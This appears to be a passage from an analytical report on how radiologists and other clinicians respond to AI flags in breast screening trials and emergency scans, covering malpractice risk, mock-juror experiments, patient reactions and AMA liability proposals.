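*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* sets out the rule used in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score was above a set threshold, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists then had to discuss the woman's images but did not have to recall her. No radiologist could dismiss the AI's flag alone, which makes this a kind of approval rule.

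*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with the AI as the other reader found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more.

A later analysis of 54,991 women examined the outcomes of consensus discussions for each kind of flag. In the figures below, the first two columns come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last is their product.

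| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

The fairest comparison is between mammograms flagged by one radiologist alone and those flagged by the AI alone, since in both cases the other two readers saw nothing suspicious. Discussion led to recall three times as often for the radiologist's flags, yet women recalled because of the AI's flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The researchers, led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, suggest that radiologists rely more on a colleague than on software, and that women flagged by AI may be recalled too rarely as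 a result.

The table shows that a lone AI flag deserves at least as much attention as a lone radiologist's, but not that the radiologists dismissed too many AI flags, because it includes only the cancers they found. Suppose five of 100 AI-only flags look alarming once pointed out, and the other 95 are plainly scars or harmless calcium. A panel that recalls only those five women has made no mistake, and a high share of them will have cancer.

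The important figure is the cancer risk among the women the panel only just dismissed. If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should recall anyone whose risk is above about 2%. The women it recalled when only the AI had flagged them had an average risk of 22%, so it may have wrongly dismissed women with a risk of, say, 5%, but there may also have been hardly any such women. The researchers planned to count interval cancers among the dismissed women once enough time had passed. They also acknowledge that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case the low recall rate need not reflect mistrust of the AI.

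The same table supports a different criticism at least as well, that radiologists trust each other too much. When both radiologists had flagged a mammogram and the AI had not, the discussions led to the recall of 57% of the women, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

### GEMINI: an extra review after the final decision

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen introduced the AI's results at a later stage. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied 10,889 women attending routine screening. Two people read each mammogram, and a third decided if they disagreed, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the images with outlines around the areas the AI had marked as suspicious. This panel could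 dismiss the flag, but it was instructed to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious ones.

This happened for 1,345 women, or 12.4% of the total. The panel recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, seven of which were invasive. Routine screening had found 106 cancers. Human readers had already discussed and dismissed four of the 11 at ordinary arbitration, so the AI's flag sometimes led the panel to review a case that had already been settled.

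The panel dismissed the other 1,290 flags, mostly very fast. It took no more than 30 seconds over 63% of the reviews. That could be a sign of careless dismissal, but the recorded reasons suggest otherwise:

| Reason for dismissing the AI's flag | Share |
|---|---|
| No notable change since the last mammogram | 53.6% |
| Benign features | 30.2% |
| Calcium in blood vessels | 7.0% |
| Scar or change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
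| No lesion visible | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the same area found no cancer | 1.6% |

Cancers tend to grow or change, so a spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is less worrying than a new one. Only the panel, not the AI, could make that comparison, like the clinician with last year's scan in the earlier example. This also explains the panel's speed, since checking whether a marked area has changed need not take long.

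Many of these dismissals therefore resulted from the software's inability to compare each mammogram with the previous one. With that ability, which de Vries and colleagues suggest adding, it might not have raised many of the 691 or so flags that the panel dismissed for this reason. Still, the panel's reasons do not prove that it was right. Some cancers grow slowly, and the researchers did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to find out how many of the 1,290 women had one.

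The flagging threshold also affected the burden. At a stricter setting, the AI would have flagged 896 cases instead of 1,345, leading to 45 recalls and the detection of 10 cancers. The additional 449 reviews therefore led to 10 more recalls and the detection of one more cancer.

Used alone, the extra review increased recalls by 11.3% and readings by 6%. The researchers also simulated a combined arrangement in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that no recall was needed. The programme would still have found the 11 extra cancers, with up to 31% fewer readings and about the same number of recalls as before. But this was a simulation, and a first reader who knows that only software will check her work may read differently.

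GEMINI also shows that a rule needs a fallback for images the AI doesn't read. The software excluded about one in ten examinations as unsuitable, and an IT fault kept the images of nearly 5,000 more women from reaching it.

### AI as the second reader

Replacing the second reader entirely with AI saves more work, but it makes arbitration more important because that is where a person first considers the AI's opinion. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this arrangement on old mammograms from two London screening centres. Google built the AI and employed several of the researchers.

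The researchers paired the original first reader's decision for each of 45,602 women with either the original second reader's decision or the AI's. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 looked at the images together and decided whether to recall the woman. The group made 8,732 of these decisions. The women's real care had taken place years earlier, so the researchers knew who had developed cancer by the next screening round, three years after the original screening.

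After arbitration, the AI arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. (The sensitivities look low because they include cancers that nobody found until after the screening.)

Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the women who later developed interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. The AI had seemed able to bring forward the detection of many cancers, but the arbitrators removed most of that advantage.

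Altogether, the arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had recalled a woman with cancer. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arrangement. The arbitrators often said that these earlier images had affected their decision. Comparison with earlier mammograms, which was useful in Aberdeen, can therefore also falsely reassure readers.

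But not all 93 decisions were human errors. In 84 of the cases, the researchers knew where the cancer was or where it later appeared. In 36 of those, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject its marks, even though the women had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. In another 20, the AI had marked the cancer but also other areas that were not cancer, which may have made the correct mark less convincing.

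The arbitrators also overruled the AI correctly 2,307 times. So about 3.9% of the recalls they overruled (93 of 2,400) involved women with cancer. A rough calculation from the study's percentages gives 2.3% for the dismissals in the arrangement with two human readers. This fits Dembrower's suspicion that radiologists hold an AI's flag to a higher standard than a colleague's. But if the 36 misplaced marks don't count, the AI figure falls to 2.4% and the gap almost disappears. (Some of the human readers' flags may have been misplaced too, which would lower their figure.)

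A strict deference rule would have recalled all 2,400 women, leading to earlier diagnosis of at most 93 cancers and 2,307 false alarms, or about 25 for each cancer. That would be worthwhile if a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only twice as bad, which was the median estimate for radiologists reading chest X-rays. Even on the first assumption, the benefit is smaller than it looks, because the next screening round found more than half of the 93 cancers anyway.

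The AI halved the number of ordinary readings among the women whose images it could read. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively. With the AI, fewer radiologists give an independent first opinion, and a larger share of diagnoses depends on the arbitrators.

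### PRAIM: radiologists who could choose

Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), tested radiologists' voluntary use of AI in screening 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, and for every examination each could choose between the usual software and an AI viewer made by Vara. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them had used the AI viewer.

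The viewer labelled more than half of all examinations "normal" in the worklist and applied a "safety net" to the 1.5% that the AI rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these images without help. If she judged them unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. She could reject the alert, but if she changed her assessment, the case went to a consensus conference, which decided whether to recall the woman.

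Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, just under half the time. The consensus conferences then recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. That is about nine cancers per 100 alerts, compared with fewer than one per 100 extra reviews in GEMINI. The difference probably has more to do with the alerts than with the radiologists. The German system showed an alert only at very high confidence, and its software used earlier mammograms when they were available. The radiologists were also reviewing one reader's decision, whereas the panel in Aberdeen saw only cases that at least two people had already passed.

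Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be too strong, because each woman had two readers and the other one could have flagged the same image without help. No one yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. The researchers plan to examine this in the follow-up.

Overall, after adjustment, they estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling slightly fewer women. The adjustment made a large difference. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

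The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" label in the worklist before they chose which software to use. Some read all the images with that label in the AI viewer, since this was quick, and then went back to their usual software for the rest. They did so because the AI viewer couldn't at first enlarge all four images at once, and because it was easier to compare annotations at a consensus conference if everyone had used the same program. These choices left more easy cases in the AI group and more women with cancer in the control group. The researchers compensated by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Their many checks gave similar results, but no statistical method can fully replace random assignment.

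Under voluntary use, some radiologists consulted the AI when its result was going to match their own normal reading and put it aside when its result might have differed, which is a problem for patients as well as for researchers. The safety net would have been triggered in 3,140 examinations in the control group, but none of the radiologists saw an alert. If those examinations had produced cancers at the same rate as in the AI group, the alerts would have led to about 160 more diagnoses. That estimate is crude, since the two groups differed and some of those cancers were probably found anyway. Still, it suggests that requiring radiologists to use the AI viewer for every image, while leaving them free to reject its alerts, could do some good with little loss of autonomy. A better viewer might have the same effect without any rule.

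### Images that no radiologist reads

If the AI identifies normal mammograms reliably, a programme could stop having people read them. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of reporting every examination the AI labelled "normal" as negative without a radiologist reading it. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. Compared with screening without AI, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, almost the same as in the actual AI group, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower.

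The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the label among 154,891 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women to find them, so about 94 healthy women would have avoided a recall for each cancer missed. If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the benefit of the avoided recalls would outweigh the harm of the missed cancers.

The result is less favourable in the control group. There, radiologists found 25 cancers among only 107,164 examinations that the AI considered normal, with only 1,162 recalls. That is about 45 avoided recalls for each lost cancer, slightly worse than the break-even point. The difference may be because the "normal" label made radiologists in the AI group less likely to notice a cancer. They spent a median of 16 seconds on images with the label and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert.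 But the numbers of cancers are small, and the two groups were not comparable to begin with. In any case, estimates of what human readers contribute should come from readers who haven't seen the AI's assessment.

In MASAI, radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 women with a risk score of 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 examinations. If nobody had read those images, the AI group would have needed about a third as many readings as it did and would have missed six of the 244 cancers it found. The radiologists had seen the risk scores, which may have led them to miss other cancers among these women.

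Such a design would need another way to deal with women who report symptoms. In MASAI, symptoms such as a lump led to about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, and a lump can matter even when the software rates the mammogram as normal.

The software's mistakes would also be harder to discover. A programme could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the cleared images, but at the rate in MASAI they would have to read about 50,000 to find ten cancers. The programme would probably rely mainly on interval cancers to detect that the software had begun to fail, and those take up to two or three years to appear.

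## How malpractice risk discourages disagreement with AI

Even when a hospital lets its radiologists dismiss any AI flag without filling in a form or persuading a colleague, some may still recall patients they think are healthy. They know that the patient may sue if a dismissed flag turns out to be right. Expected blame can therefore have the same effect as a formal deference rule.

### Why a stored flag matters in court

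In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard expected of a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty, and that this caused the injury. A missed bleed doesn't by itself prove negligence, because competent radiologists sometimes miss bleeds. Expert witnesses usually argue whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed in question.

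A stored AI flag changes that argument. The hospital may have a copy of the scan with the bleed marked and a timestamp showing that the AI marked it before the radiologist signed the report. Her lawyer can still argue that the bleed was hard to recognise, but can no longer argue that nothing drew her attention to it.

The jury also sees this flag without the others. The radiologist may have correctly dismissed hundreds of the tool's false alarms, but those patients have no missed disease to sue over. Lawsuits mostly involve dismissed flags that were right, so the AI can look far more reliable to a jury than it was in her daily work.

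European hospitals will have to keep some of this evidence once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect. Article 26 requires them to store a system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). A missed cancer can go undiscovered for years, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months could lose both the flag that would help the patient and the record of false alarms that would help the radiologist.

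### How mock jurors judged a missed finding

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues measured how much a flag hurts the radiologist's defence. Xi and Shroff (2025) describe the design in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. The 1,334 participants, all adults living in the United States, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and had been sued by the patient or family. They then answered one yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

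Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What the participant read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% |
| The AI also found nothing, and it is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% |

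The 48.8% comes from AZmed's *Beyond the Algorithm*, a blog post by a company that develops radiology AI. (Xi and Shroff at one point swap the figures for no AI and for an AI that found nothing. Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, gives 56.3% as the figure without AI.)

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, compared with 65.2% when there was no AI and 63.5% when the AI had missed it too. The 63.5% fell to 56.4% when participants also learned that the AI was wrong about only 1% of the scans it cleared.

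Compared with no AI, a correct flag therefore raised the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. These estimates are imprecise. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, about 130 people read each version of each case, and the 95% confidence interval for the bleed runs from about 5 to 28 points. Still, the results support Bernstein's warning in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

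Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong removed the penalty in the bleed case, presumably because they could see why a sensible radiologist might dismiss such a flag. But in a real trial, the lawyers could argue over which error rate to use. On the scans taken after stroke treatment, 20% of all the tool's flags were wrong, but at least 69% of the flags that contradicted the radiologist's report were wrong. The patient's lawyer would quote the 20%, although the 69% is the relevant figure for a disputed flag. A hospital can calculate that figure only if it follows up disputed flags to find out which were right.

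### Reading the scan once or twice

The same group published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026, which had 282 participants and used only the brain-bleed case. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone with a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

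The two groups of participants read different accounts of what the radiologist had done:

- Single reading: the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag.
- Double reading: the radiologist interpreted the scan without the AI, then saw the flag and interpreted the scan again.

After a single reading, 74.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff, compared with 52.9% after a double reading. Carey compares these figures with 56.3% for a radiologist who used no AI, but the follow-up had no such group, and the number matches the 2025 experiment. The radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions, which conflicts with Carey's suggestion that participants penalised the single reader for seeming to rubber-stamp it.

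The researchers did not explore why double reading helped. Participants may have credited the radiologist for taking more trouble or for forming an independent opinion before seeing the AI's, since the double reader did both. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a third group read about a radiologist who looked at the scan twice with the AI's flag visible each time.

Double reading may protect the radiologist more than the patient, because readers in the Milan mammography experiment followed the AI's altered grades almost as often when they had first answered alone as when they had not. The extra reading also takes time.

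Virtual Radiologic, an American radiology company, brings in the AI even later. Its chief medical officer, Ben Strong, told Carey that the AI checks each scan only after the radiologist has signed the report, so that it can't bias the reading. If the AI and the report differ, a second radiologist reviews the case and sends it back to the first, who decides whether to amend the report. This may catch a missed finding before it harms the patient. But if the first radiologist keeps a report that turns out to be wrong, the patient's lawyer may be able to point to a colleague's doubts as well as the AI's.

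Mock jurors are only a rough guide to what happens in court. The participants read a description with less detail than real jurors receive, heard no expert testimony and did not discuss the case. They judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, but not whether the miss caused the injury or how much money the patient should get. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice claims never reach a jury because the parties settle. Jurors' likely views still affect settlements, since both sides bargain with a possible verdict in mind.

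A jury could also magnify the effect of AI on individual jurors' votes. Suppose 12 jurors vote independently, and each sides with the plaintiff as often as participants did in the 2025 bleed case. A majority would favour the plaintiff on the first vote 56% of the time with no AI and 92% of the time if the AI had flagged the bleed. Discussion could then change votes in either direction.

### Defensive recall

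Fear of a lawsuit fits into the threshold model in a different place from paperwork. The override cost k applies to every flag the clinician dismisses, but a lawsuit follows only if the patient turns out to have the disease. It therefore adds to M, the loss from a miss. Let S be the loss she assigns to losing a lawsuit, and q the probability that a miss leads to one that she loses. She dismisses the case when:

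p < F / (F + M + qS)

We keep the earlier values of M = 50 and F = 1 and set S = 50, which means that losing a lawsuit is as bad for her as the miss itself. For simplicity, we also assume that every miss goes to trial and that q is the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff in the bleed case.

| Situation | q | She dismisses below |
|---|---|---|
| No possibility of a lawsuit | 0% | 1.96% |
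| No AI | 56.3% | 1.26% |
| The AI flags the case | 72.9% | 1.14% |

On these numbers, most of the pressure to recall comes from malpractice law, and the AI's flag adds little. If q rises to 92%, as in the calculation for a jury of 12, the threshold for a flagged case is still 1.03%, and few patients would have a risk between 1.03% and 1.26%.

The pressure could be greater in practice than in the experiments, which did not measure whether a stored flag might lead more patients to sue or make insurers readier to settle. Doctors may also overestimate their legal risk. Strong says that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim every 100,000 studies, or about every seven years. Claims are therefore rare for any one scan but common over a career, and a radiologist who has been sued may overestimate the odds of being sued again.

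Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, thinks radiologists have a strong incentive to agree with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you", he says in Penn State's article. He argues that the resulting follow-up tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and make health care more expensive for everyone. This prediction of defensive recall is reasonable, but the experiments observed the people who judge radiologists, not radiologists deciding whom to recall.

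The legal pressure also differs from a strict deference rule because it works mainly in one direction. A radiologist who recalls a patient the AI has cleared runs little risk of a lawsuit unless the follow-up itself does harm, so she remains free to act on her own suspicion.

### How patients react to disagreement

Patients can put pressure on radiologists without going to court. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that they had had a CT scan for lung cancer. Each participant read one of four results, in the form of a report in the patient's electronic record and a transcript of a follow-up conversation:

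- A radiologist working without AI saw a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months.
- The radiologist and the AI both gave that result.
- The radiologist gave that result, but the AI measured the nodule at 9 mm, put the risk at 5–15% and recommended further imaging immediately.
- The AI gave the low-risk result, but the radiologist gave the higher risk and recommended immediate imaging.

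Participants then rated their agreement with the radiologist on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.01 when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, and between 4.55 and 4.63 in the other groups. Participants were also less willing to recommend that radiologist to family and friends, and rated the radiologist lower as a provider (6.8 out of 10, compared with about 7.5). Ratings did not drop in this way when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI.

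The participants also chose between waiting six months and having the immediate scan. Without AI, 37% chose the scan, and when the AI had recommended it, 52% did. The radiologist advised waiting in both cases, so the AI's recommendation moved about 15 people in 100 towards more testing. If real patients behave this way and can get the scan they ask for, some will have the scan the AI recommended even though the radiologist was free to reject that recommendation and did.

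Some of this reflects a general preference for more medicine. About 40% of participants leaned towards taking action and doing everything possible, and they particularly disliked being told to wait when the AI advised testing. But the 19% who preferred to do only what was necessary did not agree significantly more with the radiologist who recommended less. They objected only to the radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI. All participants were imagining a scan, so they did not face the cost, inconvenience or fear of a real one.

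KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) mentions new polling that suggests more adults are open to AI in health care if a human conducts the final review. But the lung scan experiment suggests that many of them will trust that human less if he or she orders less testing than the AI recommended.

### Blame for following the AI

Agreeing with the AI doesn't reliably protect a doctor from liability either. In the 2025 experiment, half of the participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care even when the AI had also missed the bleed. The share was 56.3% for a radiologist without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share fell to about a third only if participants learned how rarely the AI was wrong about scans it cleared.

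None of these experiments tested the harm from following a false alarm, such as a complication from a needless biopsy. They also didn't test a case in which a radiologist first saw a bleed and then changed the report to "normal" because the AI had found nothing. That radiologist might look worse than any of the others, since the hospital would have her correct first answer on file.

In some cases a doctor can't tell that the AI is wrong. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the AMA's example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check what went into it. A triage system may also misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing. A radiologist is usually in a better position because she can look at the scan again.

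Court decisions provide little guidance so far. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That outcome does not settle whether a doctor who overrides a correct flag is negligent, and there seems to be no published ruling on that question. Carey writes that the legal questions about AI in radiology remain largely unanswered.

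The Alabama case suggests why developers, and perhaps hospitals, would want doctors to keep the formal authority to decide. A hospital that orders its radiologists to follow the AI risks being accused of harming the patient by giving that order. If it leaves the decision to them, it can blame them for the mistake, even if its staffing and targets left them little time to disagree. Participants in the Brown experiments answered questions only about the radiologist's duty, so the results can't show how jurors would divide the blame.

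Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. If so, hospitals that deploy it may not be able to pass all the blame to their doctors.

### The AMA's proposal for a liability shield

In October 2026, the AMA issued guidance on AI systems that perform clinical functions (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The guidance assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Later that month, the AMA published a framework that splits liability among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's legal costs (Bruce, 2026, *AMA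 lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

In November, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy that covers both following and rejecting AI. Bettelheim reports that the association wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product to be responsible if it causes a harmful error. It also wants AI companies to be required to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation.

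Protecting doctors from malpractice liability only when they follow the AI would discourage them from disagreeing with it. A radiologist could still lose in court for dismissing the AI's flag, but not for accepting it. This is a good reason to protect doctors who override the AI too.

But if the law protected refusals completely, a radiologist who missed a bleed after the AI had flagged it would be immune, while one who missed the same bleed without AI could still be liable. A narrower law could say that disagreeing with AI is not negligent in itself, and leave the jury to decide whether the radiologist read the scan competently. It could also require that jurors who are told about a flag be told how often such flags are wrong. The 2025 experiment supports this second provision.

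The main objection to a broad shield is that injured patients might have nobody left to sue. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, says patients could struggle to show a fault in an AI product. They may be unable to get information about how it works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that it caused the harm. The companies and hospitals may also blame each other, or have contracts that shift liability. If a court accepts a licence like the one in Alabama, a law that also protects the doctor could leave the patient without compensation.

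A liability shield would also weaken a doctor's reason to check the AI's work, even though the person reading the scan may be the last one who can catch its mistake. The AMA represents physicians and emphasises their legal risk, but a speaker at one of its panels said that doctors using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics. By the AMA's October principle, a radiologist who had time to examine a flagged area but didn't should bear a good deal of the blame, and much more than a doctor whose hospital made her use a system with hidden, outdated inputs.

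### Whether to write down every disagreement

Doctors often hear that they should protect themselves by documenting every disagreement with AI. This need not take much time. Suppose a radiologist reads 100,000 studies in seven years, the AI contradicts her in 5% of them, and each note takes 30 seconds. She would spend about 42 hours writing 5,000 notes, or about six hours a year. A tool that raises as many false alarms as some head CT tools do would more than double that time.

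The notes will be little use, though, if they are as uninformative as the override reasons in Riyadh. A patient's lawyer would want to show a jury a meaningless entry beside a correct flag. A specific reason, such as "same size as on last year's scan", is much better evidence of careful reading. It could still hurt the radiologist if the comparison was wrong, but then the patient has a fair complaint. A radiologist who regularly writes notes will also look careless when one is missing.

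The experiments have not tested whether a written reason for disagreeing with the AI would influence jurors. It plausibly would, because with double reading, participants judged the radiologist less harshly for having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Double reading already records that first opinion, so a hospital that uses it might ask for a written reason only when the radiologist dismisses an AI flag for a condition that would be dangerous to miss.

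A jury still can't learn from a note about one patient how often the AI was wrong about others. To find that out, the hospital or the developer has to keep the disputed flags and check what happened to the patients. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. If neither the hospital nor the developer tracks these outcomes, a radiologist on trial may have a good reason for dismissing the flag but no figures on how many similar flags were false.

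## What clinicians say about control, and what happens to their skills

Doctors have reasons to fear disagreeing with AI, but few of the doctors researchers have interviewed say it has taken control away from them. Nearly all insist that a doctor must have the final say, and most expect to keep it. Some had used AI at work, while others were imagining a tool they had never tried. None of the interview studies below followed clinicians who had to obey an AI, so they can't show what it is like to work under a strict deference rule.

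### Keeping the final say

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists at two hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich for *From resistance to reliance* (2026). All had used AI in patient care or research, for tasks such as finding nodules or blood clots in the lungs. Fifteen raised human agency and oversight, by which they meant keeping control of the diagnosis and making the final decision. Several opposed sending AI results to patients or referring doctors before a radiologist had reviewed them.

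These 15 radiologists were describing something they value, not reporting that they had lost it. Many of their practical demands were about time. All 18 said speed affected whether they would use a tool, and two would refuse even a very accurate one if it slowed them down too much. Three would accept some delay if patients benefited. A radiologist who resents a compulsory tool may therefore resent the delay more than any loss of authority.

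Grosser and four colleagues reported 2024 interviews with seven German hospital physicians who had also used AI, though for treatment. They had used a study system that helped them choose antibiotics for sepsis. Most expected no loss of clinical autonomy, but some expected pressure to cut costs, and one thought health insurers would probably want doctors to listen to the AI. The benefits they named for their autonomy all concerned saving time, and the harms all concerned clinical judgement. Because the physicians talked about both the system they had used and ones they imagined, their reassuring answers are partly predictions.

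### Limits that doctors resent, and limits they want

For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine Dutch cardiologists, two cardiology trainees and 20 patients in 2020 and 2021 about ARGUS, a tool none of them had used. ARGUS uses routine health records to identify patients with chest symptoms who probably don't have coronary artery disease and could skip a scan.

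Ten of the 11 doctors thought that the doctor should stay fully responsible for the decision. One of them said that this depended on the doctor's freedom. If a directive required one action for scores above six and another for scores below, the cardiologist would be in a "straitjacket" and, in this doctor's view, no longer responsible. That directive would be a deference rule, and the doctor's objection is that responsibility should go wherever the decision goes. (Courts may not see it that way.)

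Another of the 11 wanted a rule requiring everyone in the hospital to use the tool and stop complaining, because a few refusals would undermine "the whole system". This doctor argued that the algorithm learns from use, so it would improve faster if every Dutch hospital took part. A rule that makes every cardiologist look at the score, but lets each of them reject it, would give this doctor most of what he or she wanted without putting the first doctor in a straitjacket.

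Voluntary use would probably not produce that kind of participation. Five of the 11 doubted they would have time for the tool and suggested they would use it only when unsure. One explained that an obese patient who smokes and has diabetes takes two minutes to assess and needs no algorithm. Skipping the tool is sensible if the doctor's confidence is well founded, but Drogt and colleagues warn that this confidence may rest on bias about how heart disease looks in different patients. Three of the women they interviewed had symptoms that doctors failed to recognise as cardiovascular disease, and one of them recalled being given about five different diagnoses.

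Nine of the 20 patients said the tool should be used only if a health professional checked its output and could overrule it, even though patients like these have the best reason to want limits on a doctor's discretion. One feared that a hospital trying to save money might force cardiologists to use it. The patients seem to have wanted the tool as a check on their doctor, without either of them being bound by its answer.

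### What disagreement feels like

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, surveyed 929 doctors, and 54% felt confident that they would ignore an AI tool they disagreed with. Among those already using AI, the figure was 58%. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) cites that survey but describes much more discomfort among doctors who faced such a disagreement in a simulation.

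Their project, Shared CAIRE, had 21 doctors from Britain's National Health Service each conduct three mock consultations with actors as patients. The doctors had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section, so the project tested treatment decisions, not diagnosis. The researchers wrote the AI's output in advance. It matched clinical guidance in some scenarios and contradicted the guidance or oversimplified the case in others.

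Several doctors lost confidence when they disagreed with the AI. One said "It made me second guess myself quite a lot" after the AI went against guidance and advised recommending a vaginal birth. Another worried about having missed something. A third felt guilty and exposed but still thought the AI was wrong.

Self-doubt isn't always bad, though. Two doctors were dealing with the same patient, a lorry driver, for whom the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance. One felt under pressure to start insulin and would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. The other was bewildered by the advice and felt uncertain for the rest of the consultation. Overriding the AI would have meant departing from the guidance, so their discomfort may have been a useful warning.

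Lawton and colleagues are more worried about what they call algorithmic deference, in which a clinician follows the AI against her own judgement, perhaps to protect herself from blame. Unlike a clinician with automation bias, she has checked the output and thinks it is wrong. In the threshold model, automation bias distorts a clinician's estimate of the risk, while algorithmic deference is a response to the override cost or the fear of a lawsuit. Teaching clinicians to check more carefully might therefore correct automation bias but would not reduce algorithmic deference.

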